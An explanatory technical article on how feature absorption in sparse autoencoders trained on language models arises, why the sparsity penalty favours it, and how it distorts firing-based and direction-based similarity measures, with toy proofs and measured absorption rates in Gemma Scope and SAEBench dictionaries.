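# How feature absorption in sparse autoencoders distorts measures of similarity between related concepts

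## Sparse autoencoders, nested concepts and absorption

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a very long list. Researchers hope that each part will stand for a single concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, text in Arabic script, or words that begin with S. They usually also want to know which parts are related, and they use the answers to map the concepts inside a model, build family trees that put "dog" under "animal", and compare models.

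Feature absorption is a common fault of SAEs that affects concepts nested inside other concepts. The unit for a general concept fails to activate on some inputs where that concept is plainly present, because the unit for a more specific concept activates instead. This makes similarity measures that rely on these units inaccurate, and the direction of the error depends on the measure.

### Concepts as directions

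A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as an activation vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The individual numbers, called neurons, usually don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

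The usual explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so a token's activation vector is roughly a constant plus a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. For the token "short", the sum would include a direction for the word itself and another for "starts with S". The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. *Representational Capacity* (2026) explains that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Concepts represented this way interfere with each other somewhat, but the network can still work as long as only a few are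 present at once.

These are hypotheses, and the first has known exceptions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents days, colours and temperatures along curved shapes that no single direction captures. Still, many concepts do behave like directions, and spelling provides convenient examples. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on activation vectors labelled by first letter. The direction the classifier learns, called the probe direction, is an estimate of how the network represents "starts with S", made without using an SAE.

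### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If activation vectors are sums of concept directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of vectors. An SAE attempts this with two layers. Write $x$ for the activation vector of one token. The first layer, the encoder, computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

and the second, the decoder, computes

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

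Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ is a direction in activation space. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, adds a bias, and applies the nonlinearity $\sigma$. In the simplest SAEs, this is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, $f$, is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each unit, or latent, of the SAE. A latent fires on an input when its number, called its activation, is above zero. Each latent also has a column in $W_{dec}$, which is another direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies this direction by the latent's activation, sums the results for all the latents that fired, and adds a constant. The sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$.

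The full set of latents in a trained SAE is called its dictionary, and dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of them fired on a given token.

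Training minimizes the squared distance between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ while enforcing sparsity, which means that few latents fire. Some SAEs enforce sparsity with a penalty on the total activation, others with a fixed cap on the number of latents that may fire. Sparsity is needed because a dictionary with far more latents than dimensions can reconstruct the same vector in infinitely many ways, and reconstruction error alone can't distinguish between them. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

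Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Training sets the two separately, so they need not match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent can have a decoder direction that matches a concept exactly and yet almost never fire on that concept, because other latents take the few available slots.

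### Features and latents

Much of the literature uses "feature" both for a concept inside the network and for the SAE unit meant to capture it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) uses "feature" only for a concept that the network itself works with, and "latent" for a direction that an SAE has learned, which may or may not encode a feature.

Latents and features are easy to confuse when a latent fires consistently on the same recognisable thing, but the training objective contains no term for concepts. It rewards reconstructing the activations accurately with few active latents. Where a latent corresponds neatly to a feature, it does so because that arrangement happened to give a low loss. Where another arrangement gives a lower loss, training tends to find that one instead.

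### Parents, children and absorption

Nested concepts allow a sparser arrangement. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the parent and another its child if the parent is present whenever the child is. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give two examples: "pig" implies "mammal", and "red" implies "color". The implication runs only one way, since many mammals are not pigs. Chanin and colleagues worked with spelling, where the facts are not in dispute. The token "short" starts with S, so the feature "short" is a child of the feature "starts with S".

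In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". Anyone looking through its examples would label it "starts with S". The token "short" has both features, the first letter and the word, so one would expect a latent for each to fire. Only the latent for the word does, and it carries the information about the first letter along with everything else about the word.

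Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption. It happens because firing one latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than firing two, and can reconstruct the input just as well. The parent latent's decoder direction still points along "starts with S", but its encoder now detects "starts with S, except for *short*". The child latent's encoder detects only the word "short", but its decoder direction is now a blend of "short" and "starts with S".

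A firing gap is the set of inputs on which a parent feature is present but its latent does not fire. Researchers usually inspect a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires, which will not reveal a gap. If they do this for a "starts with S" latent, they see only S-words, and the label seems correct. To find the gap, they have to collect inputs where the concept holds and check whether the latent fires on all of them. They also cannot predict from the label which inputs the latent will miss.

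Absorption can also be partial, in which case the parent's latent still fires on the child's inputs, but more weakly than elsewhere, and the child's latent makes up the difference. Several latents can share the absorbed part. Karvonen and colleagues inspected SAEs by hand, found absorption that the original test had missed, and extended the test to detect both cases.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and Jiao, 2026) uses "absorption" in a different sense, for cases where a parent concept such as "fruit" and its children "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into one shared direction. The specific concepts lose their own latents to the general one, which is close to the reverse of what happens to "starts with S". Results about one kind of absorption do not carry over to the other.

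### How absorption differs from feature splitting

Feature splitting is related to absorption but more benign. Bricken and colleagues used the term when they found that one latent in a small dictionary often became several in a larger dictionary trained on the same network. Their smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. The next size up had three. One fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text. Splitting can go much further. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a "San Francisco" latent that became two latents in a dictionary four times the size and eleven in the largest one.

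When a latent splits, people can still recognise what each new latent represents, and together the new latents cover roughly the same inputs as the original. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Combining the two recovers the general concept with very little loss. Whether one latent or two is better depends on the purpose.

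After absorption, by contrast, the general latent is still in the dictionary and still appears to represent the same concept, but it no longer fires on some of its cases. Those cases are instead covered by latents that nobody would think to check, such as the one for the word "short". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the difference in terms of sets. In splitting, a broad set of inputs divides into narrower sets that barely overlap and together make up the original. In absorption, the set of inputs on which the parent's latent fires leaves out some of the child's inputs.

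Feature splitting and absorption are not perfectly distinct. Chanin and colleagues introduced absorption as a problematic form of splitting, and a single dictionary can contain both. For example, it can divide a letter between an uppercase and a lowercase latent, each of which fails to fire on some of the tokens it should cover.

### Why researchers compare latents

A list of millions of latents is of little use unless it is organised, and the most natural way to organise it is to put related latents near each other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* does this for the Golden Gate Bridge latent and finds latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio close by, Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further out, and tourist attractions in other countries further still. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic concluded that the model's internal organisation of concepts matches human notions of similarity at least somewhat.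 The evidence for this claim about the network is a set of distances between latents.

Other researchers look for hierarchy by searching a dictionary for pairs in which one latent fires only when the other does, and they interpret the first as the child of the second. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) review this practice in *Tree SAE* and argue that the test accepts many pairs with unrelated meanings. Absorption could also cause the test to reject true parent-child pairs.

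Latents come in no particular order, so latent 500 in one SAE has no special connection to latent 500 in another, even when both were trained on the same data. Checking whether two training runs produced the same features therefore requires matching their latents by similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) did this and found many latents with no close counterpart in the other run. *SharedSAE* (2026) makes similar comparisons across different language models.

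Researchers also compare whole inputs by their latents. An input's signature is the set of latents that fire on it. Bolik and colleagues use the overlap between signatures to estimate how similarly a model represents two words, such as "hawk" and "penguin".

### Two ways to measure similarity

Nearly all of this work relies on one of two ideas. Under the first, two latents are similar if they fire on the same inputs. Some measures record only whether each latent fired, while others also compare how strongly. Some require both latents to fire on the same token, whereas *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) counts two latents as firing together if both fire anywhere within a stretch of 256 tokens. All of these measures require running text through the network, but they can compare latents from different networks because they need only a common set of inputs.

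Under the second idea, two latents are similar if their directions, normally their decoder directions, are similar. This measure takes little compute because the directions can be read from the SAE's weights without any text. It is also the measure used for the Golden Gate Bridge neighbourhood. However, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) observes that two latents that write in similar directions may never be active on the same tokens.

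Many researchers treat similarity in firing and similarity in direction as rough substitutes, and there is some evidence for this. Li and colleagues grouped the latents of one dictionary by firing and then by direction, and the groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. But they compared only a few very large groups, such as code and mathematics versus ordinary English, so their result is weak evidence that the measures agree on a particular pair such as "short" and "starts with S". Bhalla and colleagues wanted to find the latents that jointly cover one curved concept. They concluded that similar directions need not be enough and used patterns of joint firing instead. As a precaution, *Beyond SAEs (2026)* matches latents between training runs once by firing and once by direction, and repeats its comparison with each pairing.

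Two hypothetical dictionaries for the same network illustrate the problem absorption causes. In the first, "starts with S" and "short" each have a faithful latent. In the second, the "short" latent has absorbed its parent, "starts with S". Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation vector for "short" equally well. They differ only in which latent represents the word's first letter.

In the first dictionary, the two latents fire together every time the word "short" appears. In the second they never fire together, so a researcher could easily take them for unrelated or even mutually exclusive concepts. Comparing the latents' decoder directions leads to the opposite error. The angle between them in the first dictionary matches the angle between the two concepts in the network. In the second, the "short" latent's direction includes part of its parent's, so the two latents look closer than the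 concepts are.

In practice, a researcher has one trained dictionary and does not know whether absorption has occurred in it. If two latents never fire together, the network may treat their concepts as unrelated, or one concept may always imply the other, which is the condition under which absorption improves sparsity.

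## How the sparsity penalty moves a parent's direction into its child

The absorbed dictionary reconstructs "short" as accurately as the faithful one, with a lower sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case, using a family of dictionaries that ranges continuously from no absorption to complete absorption.

### The construction

The case has a parent feature with direction $f_1$ and a child feature with direction $f_2$ in the network's activation space. The directions have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $f_1 \cdot f_1 = f_2 \cdot f_2 = 1$ and $f_1 \cdot f_2 = 0$. Each feature is either absent or present with strength 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so the only possible inputs are $0$, $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$. In the spelling example, these correspond to a token that doesn't start with S, an S-word other than "short", and "short".

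The SAE has one latent for each feature, a ReLU and no biases. Its weights depend on a single number δ between 0 and 1, the absorbed share:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At δ = 0, each latent detects its own feature and adds that feature's direction to the reconstruction. As δ grows, the parent's encoder subtracts more of the child's direction, and the child's decoder includes more of the parent's. The parent's decoder and the child's encoder don't change.

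Write $z_1$ for the activation of the parent's latent and $z_2$ for that of the child's. The three inputs work out as follows.

- On $0$, both activations are zero and so is the reconstruction.
- On $f_1$, the parent's latent gives $z_1 = (f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot f_1 = 1$ and the child's gives $z_2 = f_2 \cdot f_1 = 0$. The reconstruction is $f_1$.
- On $f_1 + f_2$, the parent's latent gives $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and the child's gives $z_2 = 1$. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$.

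The terms in δ cancel on the last input, because the child's latent adds exactly as much of the parent's direction as the parent's latent no longer adds. Reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ.

The sparsity cost is not the same for every value. Chanin and colleagues use the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all activations multiplied by a constant λ. An input with only the parent contributes a sum of 1, and an input with both features contributes $(1 - \delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ the probability of both together, the expected sum is

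$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

The sparsity penalty's slope in δ is $-p_{11}$, so as long as the child ever occurs, more absorption lowers the penalty. The minimum is at δ = 1, where the parent's latent doesn't fire on any of the child's inputs. Any positive λ, however small, favours complete absorption.

There is an obvious objection to this. The child's decoder direction has length $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, so it gets longer as δ grows, and an SAE can always shrink its activations by lengthening its decoder directions. Part of the saving might be an accounting trick. Many SAEs rule the trick out by fixing every decoder direction at length one. In that case the child's activation has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to give the same reconstruction, and the cost of an input with both features becomes

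$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}.$$

This penalty is 2 at δ = 0 and about 1.41 at δ = 1. Its slope, $-1 + \delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, is always negative, so the penalty still falls as δ increases, but the total reduction on each such input is about 0.59 instead of 1. The faithful dictionary reaches the point $f_1 + f_2$ along two sides of a square, while the absorbed one follows the diagonal. Some SAEs leave the lengths free and penalize each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this version has the same optima up to scaling, so the reduction of about 0.59 applies there too.

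A penalty that counts active latents falls only when δ reaches 1, because two latents fire on the child's inputs for every smaller δ and one fires at δ = 1.

### Training on features known in advance

The proof shows that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, but not that training produces it. To test whether it does, Chanin and colleagues built a toy model with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, always at strength 1. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such inputs.

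When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them, with one latent for each and matching encoder and decoder directions. The researchers then made one of the rare features (the child) occur only where the common one (the parent) did. They kept the child's overall rate at 5%, so it appeared on one in five of the parent's inputs. As in the proof, the parent's latent kept a correct decoder direction but stopped firing wherever the child was present, and the child's decoder direction became a blend of the two features. The SAE recovered the other two features, which were still independent, as cleanly as before.

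Only the dependence had changed, so it must have caused the absorption. The incentive was modest, since complete absorption lowers the pair's expected activation only from 0.30 to about 0.27 when $p_{11} = 0.05$, $p_{10} = 0.20$ and the decoder directions have unit length.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a tree of features in 20 dimensions. In a standard SAE, the parent's latent again stopped firing when its children were present. A second SAE was trained with a different objective, under which the first few latents also had to reconstruct the input without the rest. If an early parent latent doesn't fire on the child's inputs, this reconstruction is poor, because the child's latent isn't there to compensate. The second SAE recovered the true features, and its parent latents stayed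 active whichever children were present. Both SAEs were trained on the same data, so absorption requires both nested features and an objective that rewards it.

### Partial absorption

Real features vary in strength, and few implications are free of exceptions. Chanin and colleagues relaxed each assumption in turn and published sample activations from the trained SAEs:

| Toy model | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
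|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The construction with unit-length decoder directions fits these numbers closely. In the first model, the parent's latent reads 0.22, which implies δ = 0.78. The child's latent should then read $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} \approx 1.27$, which matches the observed value. In the next two rows, which also fit, the child's latent supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction regardless of how much is present. The parent's latent supplies any shortfall, which is 0.12 when the parent's strength is 0.90 and zero when it is 0.75.

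These rows also suggest why absorption stopped short of 1. The child's decoder direction is a fixed blend of child and parent, so its latent can't add more of the child without adding more of the parent. Under complete absorption, it would always add the parent at full strength. That is too much when the parent is present at 0.90, and no latent could subtract the excess because activations are never negative. With a smaller δ, the parent's latent can add the missing amount when needed. It still fires less than it would in a faithful dictionary, which preserves most of the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

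In the second model, the child occurred with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. When both occur, the parent's latent has an activation of 0.67, which implies δ = 0.33 and predicts 1.05 for the child's latent, again as observed. The last row shows that when the child occurs alone, its latent still adds some of the parent's direction, so the reconstruction includes the parent even though it is absent from the input. The child's latent then has an activation of 0.95, which is $1/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, the value that brings the blended direction as close as possible to the pure child.

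For small δ, the error on these exceptions grows with δ², while the reduction in the L1 penalty grows in proportion to δ, so a little absorption always lowers the total loss. The optimal amount depends on the strength of the penalty and on how rare the exceptions are. This explains the direction of the effect better than its size. At the penalty Chanin and colleagues give for their toy models, λ = 0.00003, the optimal δ would be far below a third. Either training stopped well short of the optimum or this run used a heavier penalty.

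### Beyond one family of solutions

The proof compares only dictionaries on the line from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so it doesn't rule out a better dictionary off that line. It also assumes that the features are perpendicular and have fixed strength.

Dorrell removes the first restriction by deriving conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy. The analysis assumes an L1 penalty, unit-length decoder directions and an ideal encoder that finds the best activations for every input. One condition applies to a parent latent and a child latent whose decoder directions are at an angle θ. It uses the child's activation minus its mean over all inputs, divided by the distance from that mean down to the child's minimum activation. The number $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of this quantity over the inputs on which the parent's latent is off.

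If the child's latent fires only when the parent's does, its activation on the recorded inputs is always zero, its minimum, so every result is −1. The condition then becomes $\cos\theta = 1$, which requires the two latents to have identical directions. At any other angle, some small change to the dictionary lowers the loss, so the faithful arrangement of "short" under "starts with S" is never optimal, whatever the angle between the two features. Absorption satisfies the condition because it lets the child's latent fire while the parent's is off. The range then extends upward from −1, and if each latent is off at least half the time, it covers every possible angle.

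Dorrell also looked for violations in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found none on the kind of text used for training. The search covered 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, so on that text none of these pairs were strictly nested in the way the condition excludes. Violations did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and they tended to be pairs in which one latent fired only when another did. Meeting the condition is necessary for a dictionary to be optimal, but not sufficient.

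Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a stronger result for two nested features. A proof from a research agenda called MAIS shows that the best possible dictionary has one direction along the parent and the other along the normalized sum of parent and child, which is the δ = 1 end of the construction. This proof also assumes ideal activations for every input.

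Many recent SAEs have no L1 penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations on each input and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* activations per input across a batch. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 perpendicular features. The parent was present on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and the other ten features on 15% each. With an average of two active latents per input, the SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

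An average input contains 10 × 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the budget allows. If the parent's latent stays off whenever the child is present, the average falls to 1.90, which is within the budget. Under a fixed budget, absorption leaves room for another feature, so it improves reconstruction instead of lowering the penalty.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) derive absorption without any penalty term for ReLU, TopK and similar SAEs. They prove that hierarchical concepts create absorption patterns that are partial minima of the reconstruction loss, meaning that changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss. Training could get stuck at such a point even if a better dictionary existed. However, their analysis uses an approximate loss that scores each feature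 when it appears alone, and a child like "short" never appears without its parent.

None of these results guarantees that a larger SAE will learn the predicted blend. Plascencia trained SAEs on 256 features packed into 64 dimensions, so the features overlapped, and let their strengths vary. Across 200 training runs under a fixed protocol and 3,300 more with a faster training method, no latent settled on a clean blend of two features, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair, and no run recovered the full set of true features. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but mostly with directions that matched neither a true feature nor a clean blend. In the 200 protocol runs, between about a quarter and half of the latents fired on each input, at least ten times the density of the true features. SAEs trained on language models are usually far sparser, so these runs are little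 evidence of whether those SAEs absorb features, but they do show that training can find a dictionary very different from the best one in theory.

The model of one parent and one child is also too simple. In trained TopK SAEs, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found that absorption was spread over many latents, each taking over only about 1% of the tokens that the parent's latent missed. In 99.99% of cases, neither the absorbing latent nor the parent's latent was nested inside the other. Some of this is expected, since complete absorption leaves two latents that never fire together. But the paper also describes absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other, and the model can't represent that.

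A blend of parent and child directions isn't always a sign of absorption. *Feature Hedging* (2025) analyses an SAE that has one latent to represent two nested features. Reconstruction error is lowest when the latent's direction lies between the parent and the sum of parent and child, because representing both features imperfectly leaves less error than representing one perfectly. This blend comes from having too few latents, not from the sparsity penalty.

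### When several children collapse into one direction

In *HiPACE*, Zhang and colleagues derive an exact threshold for their own kind of absorption, the collapse of several children into one shared direction. Their model has a parent direction $v$ and children $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$. The $r_i$ are what is distinctive about each child. They have length one and are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and α sets how large the distinctive part is. If *k* children are present, the input is

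$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i,$$

with the sum running over those *k* children.

Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of encoding this input when each active latent costs λ. A dictionary with one latent per child reconstructs it perfectly with *k* active latents, at a cost of $\lambda k$. A dictionary with a single latent for $v$ captures $kv$ and loses the rest. The lost part has squared length $\alpha^2 k$, so the total cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The single latent is at least as cheap when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which rearranges to

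$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

The threshold is $2\alpha^2$ when two children are present, and it falls towards $\alpha^2$ as more are added. Collapse never lowers the loss when only one child is present.

Absorption in the sense of Chanin and colleagues requires only one child and a positive penalty of any size, and it loses no information, whereas collapse requires several children and a heavy enough penalty, and it discards what distinguishes them. The two uses of "absorption" also conflict, because the uncollapsed dictionary in *HiPACE* has child latents that each contain the whole parent direction, which Chanin and colleagues would call complete absorption.

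In simulations, the observed threshold fell within 15% of the predicted one in all 30 settings tested. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the simulation compared the same two costs for each input, so it mainly tested whether the most common value of *k* could stand in for a varying one. Trained TopK SAEs, a harder test, matched the predicted crossover to within one step of the latent budget in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent direction alongside directions for what was distinctive about individual children.

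Zhang and colleagues then studied Pythia-160m, a small language model, using families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent than the children. As expected, this gap was larger in families with a lower predicted threshold. With family size held constant, the correlation between threshold and gap was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. On new families it was −0.605 and −0.914, and randomly assembled families did not show the same relationship.

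The researchers developed this measure after their preregistered test failed. That test was based on which latent fired most strongly, and it gave a correlation of +0.41 where they had required −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to family size, and settled on the new measure's definition before they scored the new families. The threshold estimate uses the total number of children in a family instead of the number present at once. When family size is held constant, most of the remaining variation is in α, so the correlations mainly show that the decoder directions favour the parent in families whose members differ little.

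## How often parent latents fail to fire in trained models

If the theory is right, trained dictionaries should contain parent latents that fail to fire on some of their children's inputs. Chanin and colleagues looked for such latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Other researchers have since run versions of the same test on more than 200 other dictionaries.

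### The latent that misses "short"

The "short" example comes from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, with an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" latent, number 6510, classifies S-words with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are on S-words) with recall (the share of S-words on which it fires), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

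In a prompt containing several words that start with S, latent 6510 fired on every one except "short". Latent 1085, which detects variants of "short", fired there instead. A linear probe could still read the word's first letter from the activation vector, and the model could spell the word.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the similarity for the main latent, 6510. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on the words it detects, so latent 1085 adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally would.

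To find out whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers ablated each latent in turn by setting its activation to zero and running the rest of the model. They measured how much this lowered the model's score for the letter S relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the small part of latent 1085 that points along "starts with S".

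A cosine of 0.12 is low for complete absorption. In the two-feature construction, where parent and child have equal strength, a child's latent with δ = 1 has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent. The latent for "short" also has to reconstruct everything else the model represents about the word, and the first letter is a small part of that. So a parent latent can fail to fire at all on a child whose decoder direction has moved only slightly towards the parent's.

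### The first-letter test

To turn this case into a rate, Chanin and colleagues tested every letter. They used tokens made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and put each one in a prompt with a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They recorded the activation vector at the token itself and set aside 20% of the tokens for testing. The procedure for each letter has five steps:

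1. Train a linear probe to recognise the letter from activation vectors.
2. Find the letter's main latents with a *k*-sparse probe, a classifier that can use only *k* latents. Start with *k* = 1 and add another latent as long as doing so raises F1 by more than 0.03.
3. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
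4. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on the model's answer for these tokens.
5. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the linear probe classified correctly.

The second step keeps ordinary feature splitting out of the count. When a letter has separate uppercase and lowercase latents, both are main latents, and a token counts as missed only if neither fires. The third step excludes tokens whose first letter the model barely represents, since no latent could be expected to detect it there.

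Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the results don't depend much on the exact values. They report that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would have worked about as well as 1.0, and most absorbing latents had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe direction, well above the cutoff.

The test undercounts absorption. It requires that the main latents do not fire at all, so it misses partial absorption and would have recorded no absorption in the toy model where the parent's latent still fired at 0.22. It also requires one dominant replacement latent, so it misses cases where several latents together replace the main ones.

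The ablation test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. The model gives its answer at the end of the prompt, so it has to copy the first letter there from the token being spelled, which it does around layer 18. After that, ablating a latent at the original token has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed anything, so a measured absorption rate of zero in later layers would not be evidence about the SAE.

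Chanin and colleagues made the first measurements of absorption and found it in every SAE they tested. They tested the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, up to layer 17, and SAEs they had trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in wider and sparser SAEs and varied widely between letters, but showed no obvious trend across layers.

Changing the sparsity did not produce a reliable letter detector either, and no SAE matched the linear probe. At low L0, the main latents had high precision and low recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong letter but missed many words. At high L0, they had low precision and high recall.

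### Counting partial and shared absorption

Karvonen and colleagues revised the test for SAEBench, their suite of SAE evaluations, so that it would work at every layer and detect the cases the original missed. They replaced ablation with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. A latent with activation $z_i$ and unit decoder direction $d_i$ contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot p)$, where $p$ is the unit probe direction.

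Write $M$ for the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ for the total from the absorbing latents. The score for a token is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

It applies only if the probe classifies the token correctly and $M$ is smaller than $x \cdot p$, the amount of the letter's direction in the activation vector. Otherwise, the score is zero. The dictionary's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

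In the construction with one parent and one child, the parent's latent contributes 1 − δ on the child's inputs and the child's latent contributes δ, so the score equals the absorbed share, δ. The toy example that the original test would have missed scores 0.78.

The default settings are very permissive, however. They count every latent outside the main group as absorbing if it contributes anything positive along the probe direction, and they ignore negative contributions. Suppose the activation vector contains 1.0 of the letter's direction, the main latents supply 0.9, and unrelated latents add 0.3 and subtract 0.2. The reconstruction is exact and the main latents fall short by only 0.1, but the score is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. This test can therefore overcount absorption, whereas the original tends to undercount it. It also lacks the original's causal evidence, since a latent can add to the probe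 direction without affecting what the model does.

The SAEBench software reports a stricter figure alongside this one. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) calls this one the mean absorption fraction, which includes partial absorption, and the stricter one full absorption. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), full absorption requires that none of the main latents fires and that a single other latent supplies at least 40% of the letter's direction and has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe. Papers often call either figure "the absorption rate", so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

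### Rates by width, sparsity and architecture

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of seven architectures with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with width in all seven, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the input without the rest. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of up to a million latents. Absorption decreased as L0 rose. The researchers trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, so the wider ones had less data per latent, which may account for some of the difference between widths.

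*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* provides the most detailed figures. It applies the full-absorption criterion to 36 SAEBench SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, absorption affected 22–32% of a letter's tokens on average. The average was at most 2.4% in TopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in ReLU SAEs.

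Five of these dictionaries show other changes that accompany absorption. Here a latent counts as a child's latent if at least half of the tokens it fires on start with a given letter and it is not one of that letter's main latents.

| SAE | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Parent fires when a child's latent does | Precision of the parent's first latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.58 |
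| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.80 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.42 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 65% | 0.56 |

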